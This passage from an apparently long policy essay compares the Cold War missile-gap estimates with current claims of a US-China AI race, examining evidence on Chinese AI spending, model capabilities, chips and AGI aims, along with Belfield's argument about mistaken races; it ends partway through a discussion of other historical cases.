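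Testing was actually slow because of the missile itself. The SS-6, as the Americans called the first Soviet ICBM, weighed about 500,000 pounds, roughly twice as much as Atlas. Crews could not keep its liquid fuel on board for long, and they could move the missile long distances only by rail. The agencies later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better missile. Parkinson and Potter call ignorance of this decision the main flaw in the February 1960 estimate. They partly defend the analysts, because the Soviets kept testing the SS-6 and a country usually tests a weapon that it means to deploy. The SS-6 also launched Soviet satellites, so the tests had another use.

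Analysts then had to interpret the failure to find missile sites. Inlow calculated that a force of the predicted size would need many factories and up to 500,000 construction workers, and should have left signs everywhere. The Air Force replied that the Soviets were hiding the sites and that American cameras had not covered enough of the country. That was possible, but it meant that a photograph showing no sites was almost no evidence against a large missile force. Oppenheimer had faced the same difficulty in 1944 when he wondered whether German physicists were pretending to be ignorant.

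The Army and Navy handled this question better in June 1961. They argued that building sites for such a huge missile would be a major undertaking that American intelligence would probably have noticed. They also noted that the Soviets usually built a trial launch site at the test range before or while building real ones, and that no trial site for the ICBM had appeared there until 1960. They therefore treated the lack of sightings as evidence, and concluded that the Soviets had deployed few ICBMs, if any.

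Planning for the worst case also made the danger look larger. The State Department's intelligence director complained in the June 1961 estimate that his colleagues had given only the probable size of the Soviet force. He wanted them to add the largest size the evidence allowed, which he put at 200 launchers, though he said half as many was much more likely. A defence planner can reasonably ask for such a figure, but people easily forget the qualification once the figure leaves a secret document. When the columnist Joseph Alsop described the old estimates that September, the number he gave was a maximum of about 200.

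Khrushchev's boasts worked because they matched what many Americans already believed. Analysts who assumed that the Soviets wanted a huge missile force had little reason to doubt Khrushchev when he claimed to be building one. The boasts also suited several American interests. The Air Force wanted a large missile force of its own and always gave the highest estimate of the Soviet one. In 1958 Thomas Lanphier, a former Air Force officer who worked for Convair, the maker of the Atlas missile, told Symington that the CIA was missing or concealing many Soviet tests. Symington took him to the CIA to argue with Dulles.

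The Air Force also withheld evidence. In early 1960 it told senior officials that it had a long list of suspected launch sites, but it did not give the list to the joint committee studying the sites. The committee's chairman, an Air Force colonel, had to ask for the list in writing.

Budgets cannot explain the whole error, though. The CIA had no missiles to buy, yet its forecast for mid-1961 was nearly 40 times too high. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they gained as much from a low estimate as it did from a high one. This may have made them readier to doubt the gap, but their arguments were good and anyone could have checked them.

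### The reversal of 1961

In August 1960 the United States recovered its first film from a spy satellite, under the secret Corona programme. That mission photographed more Soviet territory than all 24 U-2 flights, though less sharply. A second mission in December brought back the first satellite pictures of an ICBM site, at Plesetsk. Analysts needed many more pictures to settle the question, because they had to show that missiles were absent from a very large country.

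Two other pieces of evidence pointed the same way. In October 1960 a new type of Soviet missile exploded at Tyuratam and killed many people, including the commander of the Soviet rocket forces. American analysts slowly worked out what had happened and, with the help of later tests, realised that the Soviets were preparing to replace the SS-6. In April 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, met British and American officers and told them that the missile gap was a hoax. He said Khrushchev had practically no ICBMs but wanted the world to think he had many, and warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have a large force.

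Popular accounts say that an intelligence estimate of June 1961 revealed that the Soviets had exactly four ICBMs. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* essay takes this from Ellsberg's memoir. The claim predates the memoir, since *The American Prospect* (1994) had reported that an estimate from later in 1961 showed only four, all at Plesetsk.

Neither of the two estimates says this. In the June estimate, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the majority put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers, but admitted they had not positively identified a single launch site outside the test range. They thought they had reasonably good evidence for at least two to four missile bases, probably with four or six launchers each, or 8 to 24 in all. They reached the higher figure by relying on their sense of the programme's pace and allowing for what they had probably missed. Only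 the Army and Navy, which estimated "a few", came close to four.

New satellite pictures in June and July led to a much lower estimate. On 6 September the CIA's acting director told President Kennedy, in a paper attached to Cabell's *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor, September 6*, that the earlier estimate of 50 to 100 launchers was probably too high. The agencies issued a new estimate on 21 September, which the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reproduces. By then they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where the Soviets were most likely to deploy ICBMs, and had found that many of the suspected sites were not ICBM sites. They now put the force at 10 to 25 launchers. The low figure allowed for the possibility that the Soviets could fire only a token salvo from a few launchers at Tyuratam and perhaps Plesetsk.

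The number four comes from what the agencies learned later. In their October 1963 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), they concluded that the Soviets had deployed the SS-6 on only four launchers at a single base. Ellsberg was therefore right about the Soviet force but apparently wrong about the June estimate. He told The Real News Network that he had seen a new estimate at the Pentagon without the clearance for it, and that somebody had broken the rules by telling him about it. Perhaps an official gave him a lower figure than the one on paper, or he combined the estimate with what he learned afterwards.

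The correction was much slower and harder than the popular version suggests. Ten months after the first satellite pictures, most of the agencies still believed the Soviet missile force was at least twelve times its real size. Kennedy's intelligence agencies were not telling him in June that the United States was far ahead, so The American Prospect's view that he was quickly convinced of this is also hard to accept.

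Ellsberg could not share the news with his colleagues at RAND, because they would all have lost their access to secrets. They went on studying how to survive an attack by missiles that did not exist. The Soviets could have built many more missiles in the three years after their first test, but had not, and those were the only years in which they might have been able to disarm the United States. Ellsberg inferred that they were not bent on conquering the world as Hitler had been.

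The evidence supports only part of that inference. It shows that Soviet leaders had not rushed to prepare a surprise attack. But a government with very aggressive aims might also have refused to spend heavily on a clumsy missile when a better one was coming. In September 1961, the agencies still believed that the Soviets wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as practicable.

Alsop, who had done much to spread the idea of a missile gap, reported the main finding in the *Washington Post* four days after the agencies agreed on it. On 21 October Roswell Gilpatric, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, officially confirmed it in a speech, saying that even after a surprise attack the United States could strike back at least as hard as the Soviets could strike first.

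Ellsberg says the United States had about forty ICBMs by then, while The American Prospect says 185. The lower figure is more believable because the 1957 plans provided for only 65 by 1961. By either count, the United States had at least ten times as many as the Soviet Union.

### The effect on American forces

The United States was already building ICBMs before the scare began. Eisenhower had given them the highest national priority in 1955, and the Navy had started work on what became the Polaris submarine missile soon afterwards. Atlas first flew two months before the Soviet test. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* essay argues that a mistaken sprint hastened the arrival of ICBMs. That claim is too strong for the first American missiles, but the sprint may well have increased how many followed and how quickly. According to Bird and Bird, the United States began or accelerated about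 a dozen strategic attack programmes at the same time after the Soviet successes of 1957.

Kennedy and his Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, took office in January 1961 looking for a quick way to close the supposed gap. *Promise and Power* (Shapley 2013), a biography of McNamara, says the quickest was to speed up the Polaris submarine program. Each submarine carried sixteen missiles with a range of 1,200 miles and could stay underwater for weeks. The submarines were a sensible purchase even without a missile gap, because American bombers were vulnerable on the ground and the Soviets could not easily find submarines. A force that can survive an attack also gives a country less reason to fire early in a crisis.

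The number of Minutemen, the smaller land-based missiles that followed Atlas, is harder to defend. According to Gresham, McNamara wanted to match it to the Soviet force, so he depended on estimates that the Air Force's bomber command had inflated. The command's head, General Thomas Power, wanted 10,000 Minutemen. The United States eventually built about 1,000, which was still roughly eleven times the whole Soviet ICBM force of mid-1963.

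By then nobody could blame the missile gap, because the agencies had corrected their estimate a year before the first Minutemen entered service. In March 1963 they reported, in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63, March 22* (1963), that they saw no sign of the Soviets trying to match American numbers. The government could have cut its plans much further than it did. The false belief helped start a large programme, which then continued without it, as the Manhattan Project had after 1943. In the spring of 1963 Kennedy asked his national security adviser for a study of how the mistake had happened.

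### Berlin and Cuba

Some writers also connect the missile gap with the crises over Berlin and Cuba. In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to accept new arrangements for Berlin, probably hoping fear of his missiles would make them give way. They did not, and he let the deadline pass. He renewed the demand in June 1961, and East Germany began building the Berlin Wall in August.

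Gilpatric's speech came too late to have caused any of this, but critics think it made matters worse. Khrushchev had withdrawn his latest deadline four days earlier, during a Communist Party congress, and may have seen the speech as a deliberate humiliation. A week after the speech, American and Soviet tanks faced each other at a Berlin checkpoint. On 30 October the Soviets exploded the most powerful bomb ever tested. Khrushchev had announced that test on 17 October, before the speech, although some accounts treat it as a reply to Gilpatric.

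The link with Cuba is more plausible. In September 1961 the agencies estimated that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, which could hit Europe but not the United States. From Cuba, these missiles could reach American cities, so Khrushchev could partly make up for his shortage of ICBMs by sending some there in 1962. He had less need to do so while Washington believed he had hundreds of ICBMs. He also wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion and resented the American missiles in Turkey, and historians disagree about which motive mattered most. If the shortage was an important motive, Khrushchev's bluff had harmed him, because it had helped persuade the Americans to build the force he was now trying to offset.

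## Have China's AI capabilities and aims been overestimated?

When the USCC proposed its AGI programme in November 2024, one of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely looked for evidence of this in the commission's report for Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. The report, with 793 pages and 344 endnotes, mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in the sections that recommend an American programme. Lovely found summaries of China's wish to lead the world in AI, but no evidence that it was trying to build AGI. Reuters printed Helberg's remark unchallenged in a 300-word story, which Lovely expected far more people to read than the report.

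Lovely thought he was watching a second missile gap begin. His audit leaves room for doubt, however, and he does not claim to know that China isn't trying to build AGI. The commission handles classified material (it put one of its 2025 recommendations in a classified annex), so its members may have known things they could not print. But they wanted the programme and had hundreds of pages to argue for it, so they would probably have used any good public evidence. Lovely also lists technical mistakes, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. These suggest that the report's writers knew little about AI, but they could still have been right about the Chinese government.

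In a reply to Lovely, the pseudonymous writer Gwern summarised a podcast in which the American physicist Steve Hsu described meeting Chinese investors, officials and researchers in 2024. Hsu had found no interest in an AI arms race. Nobody wanted to propose spending a billion dollars on one training run without clear support from the top, and people were quietly confident that China could catch up a few years after any American breakthrough and make more money from it. This went against Hsu's usual view, as he had long predicted that Chinese science would overtake the West's. The account is one visitor's impression, reported second-hand, and he formed it just before DeepSeek's R1 changed how Chinese officials and investors talked about AI.

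### Behind then, ahead now

The comparison with the missile gap has an obvious weakness, because Americans in 1960 feared falling behind, whereas American officials in 2026 mostly say that their country leads. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that China was second and "trailing substantially", and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum as saying that the United States could not lose "the AI arms race". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's claim to be leading China "and all others".

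This weakness is less serious than it looks, because the missile gap was mainly a forecast. In November 1957 the agencies said that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs five years later. The nearest counterpart in AI is a 2021 prediction by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an official panel chaired by Eric Schmidt. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* quotes the panel's prediction that without action the United States would probably lose its leadership in AI to China within a decade. Half the decade has passed, and the United States still leads. But the government did act, most obviously by restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, so the prediction may have been wrong, or the government may have prevented it from coming true.

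Officials can also do harm by overestimating a rival they know is behind. A government that had a two-year lead but thought it had only two months would not dare to pause for the safety checks that Aschenbrenner wants.

### Claims about money and data

Before language models became famous, some Americans said their country was already losing the AI race to China. *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race* (Pascal and Hwang, 2019) quotes the presidential candidate Andrew Yang, who told a debate audience that the United States was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China right now" and pointed to China's data and research spending.

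The figure for Chinese AI spending heard most often in Washington was $70 billion a year by 2020, up from $12 billion in 2017. MIT Technology Review reported that an Air Force general used it in a 2018 speech, and that his source was unclear. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimated a plausible range for 2018 by comparing the Chinese finance ministry's spending report with government agencies' calls for research proposals and summaries of the projects those agencies had funded. They were confident that actual spending was far below the amounts being quoted. Most of the money seemed to go to civilian work such as basic algorithms and robotics, whereas the United States planned to spend most of its 2020 federal AI budget on defence.

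The finding about the total is more reliable than the one about military spending. CSET called its results preliminary, and militaries rarely disclose secret research. *MIT Technology Review* later reworded its article to be more cautious about the military spending. Even so, people in Washington had worried for about two years about a number with no known source. The 1957 forecast of 500 Soviet missiles had little more evidence behind it.

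Some argued that China's huge population and loose privacy rules would give its companies far more data for training AI. A report co-written by Jason Matheny, then CSET's director, found this advantage greatly exaggerated. Data is not "a general-purpose resource", Matheny said in remarks republished by CSET. Payment records from Shanghai may help a bank catch fraud there, but they do little for a system that writes software. He soon turned out to be right, because companies trained language models mostly on text and code from the public internet, which Americans could collect as easily as anyone.

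A third claim is harder to judge. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Alexandr Wang, who then ran the training-data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more on AI than the United States. If he meant private investment, he was almost certainly wrong, because America's was already several times China's. He could have been right about some kinds of government spending, but CSET's difficulties show how little anyone outside China knows about them.

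### The surprise of DeepSeek R1

Americans have underestimated Chinese AI too. The Biden administration treated advanced chips as a chokepoint and hoped that restricting them would keep China from reaching AGI first. Few American officials or investors expected a Chinese company under those restrictions to come as close to OpenAI's o1 as DeepSeek did with R1, released on 20 January 2025. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Investors had apparently concluded that good AI needed far fewer chips than they had thought. That was also a mistake, since demand for Nvidia's chips kept growing.

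Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that there were signs of China's AI capabilities before R1. They say that two Chinese models from 2024, Zhipu's GLM-4 and DeepSeek's V3, matched the best Western models. That is generous to GLM-4, which is most naturally compared with GPT-4, a model that was then ten months old. But V3 was available for anyone to download in December 2024, a month before R1.

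A country's resources are only a loose guide to what it will produce. The inflated claims about China concerned inputs to AI, namely money and data, while the surprise was a finished model. People who measured Chinese spending and data expected too much, and people who counted China's chips expected too little. CIA analysts had the same trouble when they estimated Soviet missile production from factory floor space.

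### How far behind Chinese models are

Anyone can test a finished model directly, and by 2026 analysts usually stated the gap between Chinese and American models in months. They find the first American model that did as well as a given Chinese model on a set of tests, then count the months between the two releases. R1 was about four months behind o1 by this method. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, reports assessments from 2026 that put open Chinese models three to six months behind the most advanced American ones. DeepSeek acknowledged a gap of that size when it released its V4 model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, puts the gap closer to seven months.

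DeepSeek has every reason to make its own product look good, so the true gap is unlikely to be much smaller than the three to six months it admitted, and could easily be larger. Companies can train a model to do well on well-known tests, and distillation can bring a model's scores close to the frontier even if its maker could not have got there alone. Rendall and colleagues say that measurements of AI ability are imprecise and often miss what they are meant to measure. The gap can also differ by skill, which a single figure doesn't show. A model can match the best in mathematics and be a year behind in another skill.

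Measuring the gap in months between releases also leaves out models that companies have built but not released. Carlos Perez, a security specialist, told The Cipher Brief that China also runs models the public cannot use, so the real gap may be smaller or larger than the published one. He is right, but his warning gives no reason to revise the estimate in either direction.

The published figures seem unlikely to be wrong by a factor of 35 or more, as the missile forecast of February 1960 was. Sceptics of that forecast could not inspect a Soviet missile, but a sceptical American with enough chips can now run a leading Chinese model on private tests that its developer has never seen. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released that model, Kimi K3, with open weights in July 2026, in what ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* calls a big week for Chinese AI.

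The American lead of a few months, the most quoted number in the debate, may not measure what matters most militarily. The Cipher Brief calls the lead militarily meaningless because armed forces take years to turn a new technology into an advantage in battle. It also quotes Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, who thinks that once models are good enough, the side that puts them to use faster will gain more than the side with the better model.

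The article then overstates China's advantage in putting AI to use. It says that China could put its technology companies to work for the military tomorrow, while the United States would first have to pass a bill. But Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025 and was the first company to put frontier models on classified networks. The two sides later fell out because Anthropic would not lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, so the Pentagon probably does have less control over its suppliers than Chinese officials have over theirs. Still, the idea that a dictatorship can immediately do whatever it chooses helped produce the forecasts of hundreds of Soviet missiles.

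### Chips

China's clearest weakness is computing power. A speaker at a Johns Hopkins University debate, quoted by IT Brief UK, said DeepSeek's chief executive had stated that the company's problem was never money but bans on shipments of advanced chips. The chief executive has a motive to complain, since he would like the bans lifted, but others, including the USCC, agree that China is short of computing power. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, describes the shortage as a real constraint for which Chinese companies have found real workarounds.

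*Kimi and Xi* suggests that the ratio of computing power may matter more than the gap between models. A country short of chips gets less work out of an equally good model, and if AI systems begin to automate AI research, the shortage will limit how much of that research they can do. Measuring China's lag in months may therefore understate its disadvantage in the kind of competition Aschenbrenner describes and overstate it in the business of selling cheap, useful models.

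### What Chinese plans call for

None of these figures shows whether China's leaders are trying to build AGI, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that they are not. They say most influential policy advisers in China do not expect AGI soon and think current methods will probably not be enough to reach it. The top leadership has not made AGI a national target, and there is no sign of a major investment in anything like a Manhattan Project. The government wants companies to use AI throughout the economy so that China can depend less on cheap exports. They think there is a race to AGI, but that it is between American companies.

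*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a blunter version of the argument, that the race began as a fiction and partly remains one. A race needs "at least two competitors trying to win", and the stronger forms of the race story come almost entirely from the West. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that a race to AGI has begun, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). Writing with Rendall in 2026, they say that China does "not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

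The public record up to 2025 mostly supports those who think China's AI aims have been overestimated. In 2017 China's State Council set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, with an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan. Lovely puts that at about $190 billion in 2024 money, and a commercial forecast already expected the Chinese market to reach $155 billion by 2030. A target of that size suggests an ambitious industrial policy rather than a plan to build AGI, which would be worth vastly more. But officials wrote the plan before anyone had built a large language model, so it is poor evidence of what they want now.

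Later documents are better evidence of China's aims. According to the newsletter High Capacity, China's "AI+" initiative is about applications and adoption and does not directly mention AGI. Xi Jinping told a special Politburo study session that AI would lead a new scientific and industrial revolution, but he did not mention AGI either. The newsletter adds that the Chinese term usually translated as "artificial general intelligence" can also mean "general-purpose AI". An official who uses the term may just want software that can do many jobs.

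Chinese businesses also use the term "AGI" in their own ways. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Zilan Qian describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that makes fun of the hype. She advises anyone asking how seriously China takes AGI to first specify what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China.

Some newer evidence points the other way. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian quotes a policy text that calls on the country to explore "pathways toward the development of" AGI. The ambiguous translation matters less here because the next sentence mentions general-purpose models separately, which suggests that the drafters meant something more advanced by AGI. Still, exploring pathways to AGI is far from building it, just as Roosevelt's research programme of 1941 was far from building the bomb factories.

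CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* warns that outsiders may be looking in the wrong place. In 2021, Beijing scientists proposed that a route to AGI might combine large models with systems that learn by acting in the physical world ("embodiment"). Wuhan is now testing a version of this approach, and there are plans to extend it nationwide. Americans who count only chips and chatbots could miss such an effort, much as U-2 flights missed the missile base at Plesetsk. But manufacturers want robots whether or not they lead to AGI, so a city full of robots would be little evidence that they do.

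Chinese company leaders describe their aims less cautiously than the government does in its documents. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called AGI his company's goal. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said the same of his company in February 2025 and described a path to superintelligence that September. They may mean it, or they may want to attract researchers and investors, as American executives do when they say such things. Either way, it is too strong to say that nobody in China is trying to build AGI, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's argument is most convincing as a claim about the government.

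ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the dispute as a debate between a believer and a sceptic, covering policymakers, laboratories and investors. The sceptic has the better case on policymakers. After DeepSeek released R1, there were more high-level meetings and new promises of money, but most of the activity was adding DeepSeek to existing products, even air conditioners. Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) for AI, but the four biggest American spenders planned about five times as much for 2026 alone. Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. That would fit a secret crash programme, but also simple worry about losing valuable knowledge or seeing executives arrested.

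### What the Chinese government has done

Governments can write anything in a plan, so their choices are usually more informative when they have to give something up. The US Commerce Department cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. When The Cipher Brief reported on this in 2026, no chips had arrived, because Beijing was quietly steering its big technology companies towards Chinese suppliers. A government racing to build AGI would more likely have taken every good chip it could get, but Beijing seems to have cared more about not depending on Washington.

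That is probably the best evidence against a Chinese crash programme, but it is not conclusive. Soviet leaders also held back at first, because they were waiting for a better missile. Chinese leaders may likewise be building up their own chip industry before making a bigger effort. The USCC reported in November 2026 that China was seeking Nvidia chips for military AI, so different parts of the state may also want different things.

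In their annual threat assessment of March 2026, American intelligence agencies called China "the most capable competitor" in AI and said that it wanted to displace the United States as the world leader by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief. The goal and the date closely match the State Council's 2017 plan. A country could reach that goal by selling the world's most popular models and robots without building AGI. The assessment is good evidence of rivalry, but it does not support Helberg's claim.

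Khrushchev boasted about his missiles, whereas Chinese leaders say little about AGI and talk about cooperation. In July 2026 Xi again called open-source AI a public good when he presented a new international AI organisation with 29 founding members and a headquarters in Shanghai. If Xi is misleading anyone, he is more likely to be hiding an AGI effort than inventing one. Analysts who learned from the missile gap to distrust a rival's boasts would not be helped by that lesson in detecting a hidden effort.

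Someone who suspects concealment should be able to say what evidence would count against it. One good reason to doubt that China is secretly sprinting to build advanced AI is that Chinese companies keep publishing the weights of their best-known models, so Americans can download them too. A government that thought it was months from a decisive weapon would surely have stopped them.

### Who gains from the story of a race

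*When the chips are down*, an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines technology companies' part in the "AI race". One of the four based the Transformer article on it. The article traces American fears of losing to China back to the State Council's 2017 plan. Companies soon began to use those fears. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restrictions on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale AI had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir, whose chief executive gave similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

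Samm Sacks of the think tank New America calls it an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The Biden administration cited the AI race with China to justify restricting chip exports, and the Trump administration cites it to argue for more power stations and less regulation. *Against racing to AGI* notes that OpenAI has used it to oppose limits on training with copyrighted material. A senator could accept that the race is real and still wonder why people cite it in support of so many things that companies already wanted.

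There is a close parallel with the 1950s, when the Air Force and Convair, which made the Atlas missile, both gained from fear of Soviet missiles. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race story a critical asset for American AI companies because it wins them support from their own government and perhaps others. *Foreign Policy* adds that think tanks that lost federal grants need other funding, and that AI suits China hawks because the United States has a lead in it to protect.

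Claiming a narrow lead also suits AI companies best. If American companies were years ahead, they could accept more regulation without losing their lead. If they were behind, officials might ask what had gone wrong. Convair had less need to claim a close race, since a frightening Soviet lead was the best reason to buy its Atlas missiles.

In 1960, claims of a missile gap helped Democrats attack a Republican president, so his officials had good reason to check them. Now both parties talk about beating China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell doing so at the same hearing in May 2025, where Sam Altman asked for regulation "that does not slow us down". The Army and Navy could also record their dissent in the intelligence estimates of the 1950s, whereas the sceptics about Chinese AGI are mostly academics and journalists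 who cannot see the secret evidence.

But we can't tell from these interests whether the claims are true. The Army and Navy stood to gain from a low estimate of Soviet missiles, yet their estimates were closer to the truth than those of the CIA, which did not buy missiles. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*, and Transformer says the fund now manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. He profits if people believe him, but anyone who sincerely believed his forecast would invest in the same things. Sincere people can also be wrong, as Ellsberg and his colleagues at RAND were about Soviet missiles.

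The critics have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which worries about catastrophic risks from AI. Coefficient Giving also paid for work at CSET and RAND that helped shape Biden's export controls, so its money has supported both critics of the race story and some of the people they criticise. Jason Matheny does not fit neatly on either side, since he called China's data advantage a myth and *Wired* later named him among the people behind the export controls. These positions are consistent, because a person can think a rival is weaker than people say and still want to keep it that way.

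### What outsiders can test

Outsiders can check many claims about Chinese models. They can download the open ones, run them on new tests and compare them with American models of the same age. They can also try the products that Chinese companies sell. Anyone who claims that China has overtaken the United States in published models, or has fallen years behind, can expect to be corrected within weeks, whereas the belief in a missile gap lasted about four years.

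Outsiders know much less about the chips, partly because sales records omit smuggled ones. The House Select Committee on China concluded in 2025 that DeepSeek had built its models at least partly with chips that American rules barred from China. If other companies have done the same, estimates of China's computing power are too low, and outsiders cannot say by how much.

Military use is harder still to judge. The Chinese army is using DeepSeek in its effort to modernise its medical services, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, but few people would find that use threatening. China is also introducing autonomous drones and planning to use them in swarms, but nobody can tell from a parade or a published doctrine whether they would work against an enemy who jams their signals. The Pentagon has struggled to turn prototypes into systems that soldiers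 trust, and the Chinese army probably has similar difficulties, though this is only a guess from the American case.

China's open models are the best evidence of its AI capabilities, but they may not remain available. At the Shanghai conference, leaders of Chinese laboratories told the Asia Society's visitors that the government was not pressing them to close their models, while press reports said Beijing was considering restricting exports of the most advanced ones. Such restrictions might mean that China had begun a sprint, or only that it had copied American export controls. Either way, outsiders would have to judge the strength of Chinese AI from budgets, buildings and official statements, as the CIA once had to judge the Soviet missile force.

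## When a race may be mistaken: deciding without knowing the rival's plans

The American government may have to decide whether to start an AGI crash programme before it knows whether China has one, since the public evidence on Chinese aims is incomplete. Haydn Belfield, then a catastrophic-risk researcher at Cambridge, argued in 2022 that Americans had faced such a choice twice before and misjudged the rival both times.

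He argues that in the 1940s and again in the 1950s, some of the ablest people of their generation wrongly believed that a totalitarian enemy was rushing to build a terrible weapon. The main effect of the American effort was therefore to make a dangerous weapon arrive sooner, and people who work on AI could do the same with AGI. In a mistaken race like these, a state begins or continues a crash programme because it wrongly believes that a rival is running one.

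Belfield wrote for people who worry about the dangers of AI, most of whom had long warned against racing. He feared they would change their minds if a careless or malign opponent seemed to have even a 10% chance of reaching AGI first. They might then write the next Einstein letter or Gaither Report. He thought the most likely result was an American project, perhaps with close allies, costing 0.4% of GDP, or about $84 billion a year at the time.

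He found the atmosphere at RAND in the late 1950s uncomfortably familiar. Ellsberg's colleagues worked through the night, talked only about work at lunch and felt that they understood the danger better than the President did. Ellsberg told his former academic adviser that he would gladly work there without pay. The resemblance is a reminder that sincere, clever people can be wrong together, but it is weak evidence that they are wrong now, because people facing a real emergency also work through the night.

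Belfield makes three recommendations. First, people should be highly confident that a rival is sprinting before they support a sprint. To find out, he suggests watching whether leading researchers stop publishing, tracking where chips are and how they are used, following government budgets, and using spies to learn what officials intend. Second, people should be suspicious of secrecy, because it can keep doubters out of the discussion and flatter those who are let in. Ellsberg wrote that his clearances had been his undoing, because they gave him access to the false estimates. Third, experts should not give up their power easily. An AGI project would need AI researchers, as the bomb project needed physicists. Belfield thinks AI researchers' opposition to autonomous weapons has already slowed American work on those weapons.

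The shorter version in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is more cautious and says that some sprints are justified and that even a mistaken one need not be dangerous. It also adds AI expert Missy Cummings's point that a country can fake AI advances fairly easily and so lure others into spending heavily to copy something that doesn't work.

### What anyone could have known

An obvious objection is that Belfield judges people by what historians learned later. He accepts that the scientists were arguably right to push for the bomb, given what they knew, and says his point is about the value of better information. But this reply weakens his first recommendation, because nobody in 1941 could have been highly confident that Germany was sprinting. If the scientists were right to go ahead anyway, high confidence can't be a condition for every sprint, and the confidence a government needs must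 depend on what it stands to lose.

The timing of the rivals' decisions also makes his advice harder to follow. Germany decided against building a bomb only after Roosevelt had approved the research, and Soviet leaders seem to have limited their first ICBMs only after the Gaither Report. No spy could have reported these decisions when Americans first became alarmed, because the rivals had not yet made them.

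Better intelligence could still have helped later. Roosevelt did not approve the full-scale factories until December 1942, six months after Speer had chosen rockets. A government that commits in stages and reassesses its rival before each one can use intelligence that did not exist at the start. It also has to be able to stop. Belfield thinks stopping a sprint is probably harder than not starting one, because a large programme creates people and institutions with an interest in continuing it.

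Another objection is that there was a race between 1939 and early 1942, though a slow one. Belfield says that no country other than the United States had a serious nuclear programme during the war, which is true if "serious" means building factories. But German and American physicists were doing similar research, and either country might have gone further. The scientists who feared Germany were right that it was doing the research, but they wrongly expected it to go on to a larger programme.

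The same distinction applies to AI. American and Chinese companies do compete, but Belfield's argument concerns the further belief that the Chinese state is making, or will soon make, an all-out effort to reach AGI first.

Belfield's claim that the American efforts made the danger arrive sooner depends on guesses about what would have happened without them. He suggests that the bomb would have come perhaps a decade later and ICBMs about five years later. A decade is plausible for the bomb, because a peacetime Congress would hardly have spent so much on an unproven weapon. But scientists in Britain and the Soviet Union were also pressing for a bomb, so someone else might have built one within a few years of the war. Belfield wonders whether international control would have been easier if the bomb had come after Stalin's death in March 1953. It might have been, unless Stalin had got the bomb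 first. Five years looks too high for ICBMs, since the United States was already building them before the missile-gap scare began.

### The choice of cases

Belfield picked two episodes because they were mistakes, so they can't show how often a feared race turns out to be real. He mentions several others, only some of which were mistakes.

The bomber gap is the closest to Belfield's main cases. From 1954 to 1957, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had, or would soon have, hundreds of long-range bombers. Belfield reports that it had only 30 M-4 jet bombers in 1956 and built only 93 in total, and that design flaws kept them from reaching the continental United States. He leaves out the Tu-95, a propeller-driven bomber that could reach it, but even counting those, the Soviets had far fewer than the predicted 500. Over the same years the American fleet grew to more than 2,500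 bombers. The scare explains only part of that growth, because most of them were B-47s, which the Air Force had started buying in large numbers during the Korean War.

In the 1970s, the Soviet Union misjudged American plans for biological weapons. President Nixon had renounced these weapons in November 1969, and his administration destroyed the American stocks. In 1972 both countries signed a treaty banning them. Soviet officials thought that American genetics was ahead of theirs and assumed that the Americans would cheat. Partly for that reason, the Soviet Union broke the treaty and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people.

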